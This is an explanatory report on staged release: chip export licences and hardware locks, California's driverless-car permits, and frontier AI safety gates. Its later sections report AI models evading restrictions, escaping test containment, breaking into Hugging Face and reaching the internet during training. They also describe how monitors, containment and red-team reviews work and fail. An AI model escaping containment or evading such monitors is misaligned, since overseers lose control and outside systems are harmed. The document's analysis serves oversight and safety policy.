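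BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January 2026, sets terms for selling certain chips to China, with a cap on volume, checks on customers and testing by an outside laboratory. Outsiders learned how many chips BIS had approved only when the chairman of a congressional committee used a legal power to release the records. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and that it's still unclear how many of the chips were shipped.

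### Licences that run out

Once the chips have arrived, a government's main threat is to refuse the next batch, which has little effect on a buyer that already has enough. Offline licensing would give the government some control after delivery. A chip would run normally only while it held a valid licence, and each licence would cover a fixed amount of computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licences as cryptographic keys that act as temporary passwords. The licensing is "offline" because the chip can check a licence without an internet connection, so an operator could deliver one on a memory stick.

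An operator first asks the licensor, which could be a regulator or the manufacturer, for permission to use a chip. If the licensor agrees, it creates a small file that identifies the chip and states how much work the chip may do, then signs the file with a secret key. The chip stores a matching public key, which can verify the signature but can't produce one. Because the file identifies a particular chip, the operator can't use it on another.

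The chip counts its operations or memory transfers and subtracts them from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until the operator gets another licence. Before renewing, the licensor can ask for evidence, such as an inspection showing that the chips are still in the declared building. If the evidence is inadequate, the licensor can refuse to renew without having to recover the chips.

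The size of each licence determines how often the licensor can decide whether to grant another. In a hypothetical example, an operator has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and wants to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At full speed, the run would take 116 days.

| Work covered by one licence (invented example) | Most that 10,000 chips can do before renewal | Licences each chip needs for the run |
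|---|---|---|
| 1 day at full speed | 8.6 × 10²³ operations | 116 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

With 30-day licences, the licensor has three chances to stop the run. With one-year licences it has none, and the operator could complete three such runs before having to renew. Daily licences give the most control, but a lost file or a slow official could stop the whole data centre. Such a false hold would be expensive because chips lose value while idle.

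These licences limit how much work a chip can do rather than when it can do it. A licence that lasts 30 days at full speed would last 75 days at 40% of full speed, and a smuggler could leave a chip switched off and use its allowance later. To make a licence expire on a fixed date, the licensor would also need a clock that the operator couldn't reset.

A licence doesn't identify what the chip is computing. Like an ACCESS credit, it is used up at the same rate whether the computation is for a flood forecast or a dangerous model. Offline licensing can therefore enforce a decision about an operator, but the evidence for that decision has to come from elsewhere.

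### Flexible hardware guarantees

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie and colleagues proposed that the hardware supply some of that evidence. They would add a separate processor that monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure would surround both and respond to tampering. The design would be open for inspection, and the parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

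This would allow conditions that a simple meter can't check. The processor could add up the computing used for one training run across many chips, or confirm that a developer had run an agreed capability evaluation on a particular model. It could then give an outsider a signed result without revealing the model. In a staged scheme, the chips might do the first part of a training run freely, then continue only after the processor confirmed that the evaluation had taken place and its result met the agreed limit.

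Such a trigger would act faster than an inspector and make misreporting harder for the developer. But the processor can only apply the test it is given, so if the evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the hardware will enforce a false pass. Two countries that distrust each other would also both need to be satisfied that the processor had no hidden functions, which is why Petrie and colleagues want an open design.

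### How close the technology is

Simple licensing needs the least new technology. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing chips could potentially support it within a year through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. The chips would need three fairly common security features. The first makes the chip reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. The second prevents the operator from reinstalling an older version that doesn't require licences. The third is secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, so that the operator can't reuse a licence by restarting the chip.

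The same design remains open to physical attack unless manufacturers also change the hardware, because the buyer has the chip and can probe it indefinitely. An attack is worthwhile to a smuggler only if unlocking each chip costs less than the chip is worth, but a government that badly wants the computing power can accept a much higher cost. If the weakness is in firmware that all the chips share, one successful attack could unlock all of them.

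*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes regular authorisation. It presents these features as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and as a supplement to export controls and inspections. A lock that some attackers can break is still useful for those purposes, but it would be inadequate if a government approved a sale only because it trusted the lock.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of governing AI models while people use them, a problem related to licensing chips. Fifteen relied on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. A state that holds licensed chips has at least as much opportunity to attack them, and commercial use of the components doesn't show that they can withstand such an attack.

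#### Privacy and abuse by the licensor

A simple meter shows the licensor how much computing an operator uses, which is commercially sensitive, but doesn't expose the operator's data or models. A processor that checks what the operator is computing has to observe much more, so the operator must trust it to pass on only the agreed result.

Buyers have more reason to worry about how the licensor might use its power. It could refuse a renewal because of a trade dispute, or demand a concession unrelated to AI. The US government upgraded the UAE partly for its help in a war, so a buyer could reasonably fear losing its licences if it stayed out of a future war. Someone who stole the signing key could unlock chips for anyone. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in its chips, arguing that they would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

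Some of these risks can be reduced. The contract could limit the grounds for refusal, and an expired chip could slow down instead of stopping, so that a hospital using it wouldn't suddenly lose service. The licensor could also divide the signing key among several parties, so that none of them could issue a licence alone. This protects against theft of the key but makes refusals easier, because any party whose signature is required can block a renewal. Letting a majority sign would stop a single party from blocking renewals, if the buyer and the seller could agree on who should have a vote.

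### Rented chips and other suppliers

A company that can't buy chips can rent them in another country. For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity wasn't itself subject to export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Licences on the chips wouldn't prevent such rentals by themselves, since a licensed chip in Malaysia works equally well for a customer in China.

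BIS changed its position in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 750 chips would take more than four years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. A customer could apparently rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but chips that are far apart and poorly connected are much less useful for a single large run.

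The rule also covers chips already delivered. A data centre that starts to provide this much computing to such customers needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for something else. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS still can't switch the chips off, so it warns that centres without a licence by then "face future export restrictions" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

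That threat seems to have had some effect. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips. But the rule may face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough.

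Computing power is easier to release in stages when it is rented out than when chips are sold. Without special hardware, the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access within minutes or offer the customer more computing power the next month. A government worried that it can't take chips back after delivery could therefore prefer to approve rentals from operators it trusts rather than chip sales. The customer then depends on the operator, and the operator's government has to be willing to enforce the terms.

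Buyers who dislike the conditions can also look for another supplier. ServerNews reports that the Chinese company Huawei tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE while the country was waiting for American ones. If strict terms drive buyers to a supplier that imposes none, the United States loses the sale and its influence over how they use the computing power. This is a good reason not to impose licences on customers who can already buy chips without them.

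The case for licences is stronger where the alternative is a ban. The 2024 firmware proposal argues that licences might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, and these customers may prefer a restricted chip to none. The UAE has already accepted demanding terms to get American technology, with G42 reportedly giving up its dealings with China. As rival chips improve, buyers will be less willing to accept such terms.

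## Driverless car permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets a company put an AI driving system on public roads in stages, first with a person ready to take the wheel, then with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally as a commercial service. Croatia was to receive EU money for getting a robotaxi service running by a deadline, whereas a company in California has no deadline and must persuade the state that its cars are safe enough. The DMV can also withdraw its permission, while a government can't easily recover chips it has exported.

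### Three permits and a second regulator

The California DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, with some parts taking effect immediately and others phased in, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The conditions for cars below come from the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

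| DMV permit | Miles on public roads needed first | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None, but it must test under controlled conditions | Drive with a trained person at the wheel, without charging passengers |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | Drive with nobody at the wheel, without charging passengers |
| Driverless deployment | Another 50,000 without a driver | Run a commercial service |

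Heavy trucks need 500,000 test miles at each step, of which up to 400,000 can be outside California. A company must spread its test miles across the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which it is meant to drive. To later add an area, type of road or time of day, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the company must drive at least 25,000 more test miles and apply again.

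A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses chauffeured car services. The commission issues its own pilot permits, which require rides to be free, and deployment permits, which let the company charge. To sell driverless rides, a company must already hold the DMV's deployment permit and give the commission a passenger safety plan.

CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, are challenging the heavy-truck part of the new rules in court. Days after the union sued, the DMV issued the first truck testing permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

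### What the DMV asks to see

At every stage, the company must describe its safety case, including how it tested the software, what the car does when something fails, how remote staff help the car and how the company investigates incidents. The DMV can consult outside experts about the safety case, but doesn't have to.

The company describes its evidence but doesn't have to hand all of it over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence can be long and highly technical, and that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. Both points are fair, but a company that writes its own summary chooses what to emphasise, and a small team of officials may not know which missing test result to request.

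To get a deployment permit, a company must satisfy the DMV through testing that its system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules don't define this as a maximum crash rate. Apart from the mileage requirement, which is a clear milestone, the decision is a judgement based on documents that the company signs under penalty of perjury.

Companies must report collisions on a federal timetable. During testing, they also send the DMV monthly reports on miles driven, hard braking, system failures that made a safety driver take over, and driverless cars that got stuck in a traffic lane. After deployment, a robotaxi company reports its miles and stuck cars only once a quarter, although it is likely to have more cars on the road by then.

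The DMV used to collect reports of every disengagement, meaning each time the car or its safety driver switched off the automated mode. It dropped these reports because they included routine and precautionary interventions. A company could also have improved its figures by telling its drivers to intervene later, which could have made testing less safe. The new reports cover only takeovers caused by a system failure, but the company decides what counts as a failure.

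### What 50,000 miles can show

Fatal crashes are too rare for test miles to reveal much about them. Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, a regulator needs that chance to be 5% or less, which gives:

miles needed without a death = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

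To show that its cars are at least as safe as the average, a company would have to drive them about three times the average distance between deaths without a death. American roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, or one every 83 million miles, so the company would need about 250 million miles. The RAND study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) got 275 million from the lower death rate of an earlier year.

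| True death rate (invented example) | Chance of no deaths in 50,000 miles |
|---|---|
| Same as the national average | 99.9% |
| 100 times the average | 94% |
| 1,000 times the average | 55% |

A car 1,000 times as deadly as the average would be more likely than not to finish the required test without killing anyone. One death would raise the distance needed for the same confidence from 250 million miles to about 395 million. Injuries are more common than deaths, but if human drivers had an injury crash every 300,000 miles, a company would still need to drive 900,000 miles without one.

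Fifty thousand miles of driving can show that a car can't cope with ordinary traffic. Otherwise, the early stages are useful mainly because they limit harm while evidence accumulates.

### Limits on the fleet

In another invented example, a company has 1,000 cars that each drive 60,000 miles a year and are 100 times as deadly as the average. They would kill someone every five days. If the DMV took 22 days after the first death to stop them, they would kill about four more people in the meantime. A fleet of 100 such cars would kill an average of 0.4 people in those 22 days.

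Surprisingly, the deployment rules don't require a company to expand its fleet in stages. Adding cars of an approved model isn't on the list of changes that need a new application, although a safety case may describe the expected fleet size. A new version of the driving software isn't on the list either, so a company could drive its test miles with one version and carry passengers with another.

The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a fleet after a problem without withdrawing the company's permit. It can limit the number of cars, where, when and in what weather they drive, and on what types of road, or require a person in the car. The DMV's announcement also includes limits on speed, which the rules don't list, though their list isn't exhaustive. A company can get a restriction lifted by submitting data that convince the DMV it has fixed the problem. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before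 restricting or suspending a deployment permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information.

These smaller penalties make it easier for a regulator to act on weak evidence. A regulator that can only allow a service or shut it down will tend to wait until it is sure, and by then the cars may have hurt someone.

### Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had obtained each kind of permit under the earlier rules. In June 2022 the utilities commission let it charge for driverless rides, but only at night, in part of San Francisco and at up to 30 miles per hour. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. San Francisco's transport agencies had asked for smaller steps tied to performance. The city's fire department had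 counted more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work.

A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

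Cruise met DMV officials the following day. The DMV said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, found that Cruise staff had tried to play regulators the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging and didn't mention it.

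The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing risk to the public and misrepresentation. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the suspension in effect sent it back to the first stage.

The permit process had failed to find the fault, which testing was unlikely to reveal. When Cruise recalled its software that November, it estimated that a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test of 50,000 miles would have had at most a 0.5% chance of encountering one. Incident reporting also failed, because the DMV depended on Cruise for an honest account. The power to suspend worked, and the DMV used it to stop the driverless cars within 11 days of seeing the evidence.

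The 2026 rules only partly fix the reporting problem. A company must keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise left out what happened afterwards. The DMV can demand more, including video, and can now suspend a deployment permit over misleading information in any submission. It would be simpler to require a recording that continues until someone has secured the car.

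Cruise paid three penalties in 2024: $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted submitting a false report. The total, about $2.1 million, was about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension was probably not the only cause.

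### Waymo and its rivals

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has reached the last stage and sells driverless rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for it, including most of the Bay Area and a stretch of Southern California down to San Diego. That month Amazon's Zoox, still at the driverless testing stage, began giving free rides to the public in San Francisco. At the end of 2025, Tesla had only a permit to test with a safety driver.

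Waymo's own researchers made the most detailed crash comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the crashes Waymo reported to the federal regulator with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities. The researchers adjusted the human figures for unreported minor crashes and for where in each city Waymo's cars drove. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). In the company's later figures, which cover 96 million miles up to June 2025, the reduction was 91%.

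Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the crash reports are public and the reduction is too large for small errors in the adjustments to explain. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found a large effect when it compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles, with 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. The human benchmarks include drunk drivers and old cars, so these studies don't show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car. They also can't show whether Waymo reduces deaths, because 96 million miles of driving would produce only about one death at the national rate.

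### Objections from the industry and the cities

Companies complain mainly about delay. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* quotes Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who specialises in automated vehicles, calling the state's approach "crawl, walk, run". At least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules, and many Californian truck developers have had to test in places such as Texas. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a slow permit can lead to deaths that the cars would have prevented. But most of that harm comes from delaying a system that works, and after 50,000 miles nobody knows whether the system works.

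The DMV made several concessions. When truck companies objected to listing every route in advance, for example, it dropped the requirement. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that the industry's trade association praised the final rules as a "clear, workable path", so the burden must be tolerable, at least for its members.

Cities object that they bear the consequences but have little say. A company must notify local authorities before it starts driverless testing or deployment, but doesn't need their consent. Crash statistics also leave out many of the problems that cities object to. A car that stops in front of a fire station may delay an ambulance without causing a crash. Waymo's cars blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, even though its record on injuries was good.

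The new rules address some of this. Companies must report whether a stuck car blocked an emergency vehicle, and since July 2026 they have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area, and the company must pass on the instruction within two minutes. In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported on a further rule that penalises a company whose car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, which is a long delay during a fire.

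Police can now also send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. State senator Dave Cortese, who calls the cars "unfinished technology", doubts that the DMV's rules will change much in the short term. He has proposed a limit on how many cars one remote operator can monitor at a time. The limit would have mattered in the power cut, when many cars needed help at once, and it would make a company hire more operators before putting more cars on the road.

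## Safety gates in frontier AI training and release

Companies that build frontier models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train further or release, whereas a robotaxi company in California must convince the DMV before it takes the driver out of the car. Since 2023 several AI companies have published rules on when they will stop training a model or delay its release, and in 2026 OpenAI stopped training more than once.

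### Testing at multiples of compute

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could do a specified dangerous thing, such as give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company had to have specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

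A promise like this needs a rule about when to test for the danger. Anthropic chose to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better methods as extra operations. If a new technique gets the same performance from half the computation, a run of 10²⁵ operations that uses it counts as 2 × 10²⁵.

Suppose a company has tested a model trained with 10²⁴ effective operations and now begins a run of 10²⁶. The fourfold rule requires it to test when the run is 4%, 16% and 64% complete. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, required a test for at least every twofold increase in effective operations, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI preparedness framework*. The twofold rule adds tests at 2%, 8% and 32%, and cuts the longest stretch without a test from 48% of the run to 36%. In the 116-day run used earlier to illustrate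 chip licences, the longest gap would fall from 56 days to 42.

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that the difference could matter because a model's risks could plausibly change within a threefold increase in compute. Language models' ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold increase. To guard against such changes, Anthropic aimed to set its tests so that a model that passed was still about a sixfold increase in compute away from real danger. A model that only just passed would reach the next test with a factor of 1.5 to spare. But setting this margin requires forecasting how much more compute would give the model an ability it doesn't yet have.

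One practical advantage of the multiple is that a developer can't easily put off the test. The developer can count operations, though adjusting the count for better methods takes some judgement. What happens after the test is much less mechanical. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate, but on outside oversight they said only that they intended to explore it.

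### The promise to pause

Anthropic has since loosened its policy. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold increase as a sign that a model needed a full assessment, but lengthened the time limit from three months to six. It loosened the policy further in Version 3, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

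A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careless one will build the dangerous model anyway. But the exception works like a waiver granted in advance, and it applies when the race is closest, which is also when a developer has the most reason to rush its tests.

OpenAI has a milder exception. The Decoder reported that under its 2025 framework, the company can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall level of risk doesn't rise. OpenAI would presumably also judge for itself whether the risk had risen.

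OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model at the High level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during its development.

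On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. By OpenAI's description, that level includes being able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted because its tests had failed to show that Astra was below the Critical level, though they hadn't shown that it had reached it. A rule like this stops work unnecessarily more often than one that requires proof of danger, but it suits a danger that nobody knows how to measure well.

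### OpenAI stops and restarts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its employees' access to a model built to work alone for long periods. Some staff had been using the model under monitoring, and it got around restrictions in ways that the tests before its internal release hadn't covered. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest low in severity, so it restored limited access.

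A small first release revealed a problem before many people depended on the model, which is a good argument for staging. The replay is weaker evidence, because the developers tested their safeguards on failures they already knew about. By the time OpenAI published this account on 20 July, its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they had also broken into four other services.

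The larger stops came later and mostly concerned reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for succeeding.

| What OpenAI held back | Trigger | Evidence for continuing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on models meant for release, for two weeks (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical level | Stronger isolation, attacks on its own defences, wider monitoring | Two weeks, plus compute for monitoring |
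| Its largest planned RL run, until 28 August | The same | Smaller runs and evaluations, more evidence of alignment | A late start |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Automated attacks on its defences, followed by repairs | 11 days |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | No release on this evidence | A product launch |

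OpenAI made all these decisions itself, and no outside body had to approve a restart.

#### August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the two weeks to harden its research environments and extend monitoring. Before the break-in, it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all tool-using RL and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the incident, and for all tool-using work by Astra. A separate OpenAI post confirms that some research continued during the August stop. The company moved safety work to the new environments first.

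The first monitors are simple detectors that continuously watch a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more compute-intensive systems, which read the model's reasoning and actions. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

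OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. If 1,000 chips are generating the model's outputs, the monitors need the equivalent of about 200 more. Without extra chips, a 100-day job made up entirely of monitored activity would take about 120 days. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, but gave no figures.

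OpenAI held the largest run longer than the others because it wanted to learn from smaller runs how models behaved, whether the safeguards worked and whether there was enough evidence of alignment, meaning that a system behaves as its developers intend and accepts human oversight. This applies the venture investor's cheap experiment to training, and it depends on small runs predicting what large ones will do. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It announced no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

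#### September

About three weeks later, on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* also gives 20 September, citing OpenAI's November post. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably because a syndicated copy dropped the zero.

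The monitoring worked this time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that it flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But containment failed again, even though OpenAI had used part of the pause to improve it. The August restart therefore looks like a false pass on containment, although OpenAI had never published a condition precise enough to be sure.

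OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, and OpenAI fixed those flaws. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This claim is narrower and more believable than a claim that no route exists. Frontier models now train without live internet access.

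OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the original incident, the agents didn't reach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours after that point. To let staff act on such alerts, OpenAI built Control Room, which IT之家 reports can stop a research job's further outputs within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the research team hasn't built its own off switch.

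#### GPT-6.1 Astra and the November stages

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back. This is the clearest case of a developer withholding something from itself, because a pause in training ends in days while a shelved product may never earn anything. The decision didn't stop the product line for long, however, and by early December OpenAI was citing GPT-6.2 system cards, which are safety reports that developers usually publish with a release.

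The November post sets out a more regular procedure. A model goes through three stages, which are research, internal deployment to OpenAI's employees, and external deployment to customers, and it needs a safety review before each move. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Later the model needs wider access to be useful, so OpenAI relies more on alignment. OpenAI had already required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it.

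The post is vaguer about who decides. It says the determinations "may be reviewed" by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. The use of "may" rather than "must" suggests that OpenAI did not want to bind itself.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Two years before OpenAI's post, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers use them to justify both developing and deploying their systems.

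A developer can use a compute multiple to decide when to run a test, but needs a safety case to explain why the results, taken together, make it acceptable to continue. For an RL run, the developer might argue that training isn't rewarding bad behaviour, that the model couldn't get out even if it misbehaved, and that someone would notice and stop it. OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence on each of these points. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own containment repeatedly, keep records that agents can't alter, and have monitors that can pause a run automatically. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks the run.

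Evidence about containment and monitoring is hard to combine because their failures may be related. In a hypothetical example, containment fails in one escape attempt in 50, and monitors miss one escape in 20. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. If the skill that helps a model escape also helps it hide, the rate could approach one in 50. A safety case that simply multiplied the two failure rates could therefore understate the risk by a factor of 20.

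Testing the combined system directly requires about 3,000 attempts without an unnoticed escape to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such escapes is below one in 1,000. The same arithmetic is used for driverless cars. The attempts must also resemble what the model would do in real use, and models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising because one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for choosing between two models. But the people running a safety gate need to know whether a model is safe enough, and a test that ranks models correctly can still give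 a badly wrong estimate of how safe each one is.

OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" but accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour. Its guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment. For now the proposal amounts to requiring the best available argument, which is still better than requiring none. If developers write the argument down before a run, they can also check afterwards which part was wrong.

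### Astra's cyber skills, by type of user

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Because a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's network can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal get in, OpenAI made access depend on who requested it.

| User | Access to Astra's cyber abilities |
|---|---|
| A small group of testers | The full abilities |
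| Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Less restrictive safeguards, which OpenAI planned to introduce gradually |
| Paying ChatGPT users and ordinary business customers | The general model, which refuses advanced cyber requests |

Here the tranche is access granted according to the user's identity and purpose, somewhat as the US government approves named buyers of AI chips. Unlike a chip exporter, OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, so it can withdraw access at any time. The arrangement gives defenders a head start if OpenAI can identify them. An approved user may still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password, and the model's refusals must still work against users who aren't approved.

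On 5 November OpenAI added a separate product for this work, GPT-6 Cyber, according to the announcements listed in OpenAI's *Safety*. With a separate product, OpenAI can expand access without giving every ChatGPT user the same abilities. But this protects only against misuse by customers, not against a model that misbehaves during training, where the incidents of July and September began.

### Who checks the developer

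Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The board committee is further from the pressure to launch products, but it depends largely on evidence that employees prepare.

#### The METR and Redwood review

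METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one person to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test its monitoring of internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the testers' access to the company's code, internal documents and monitor settings, and their interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers.

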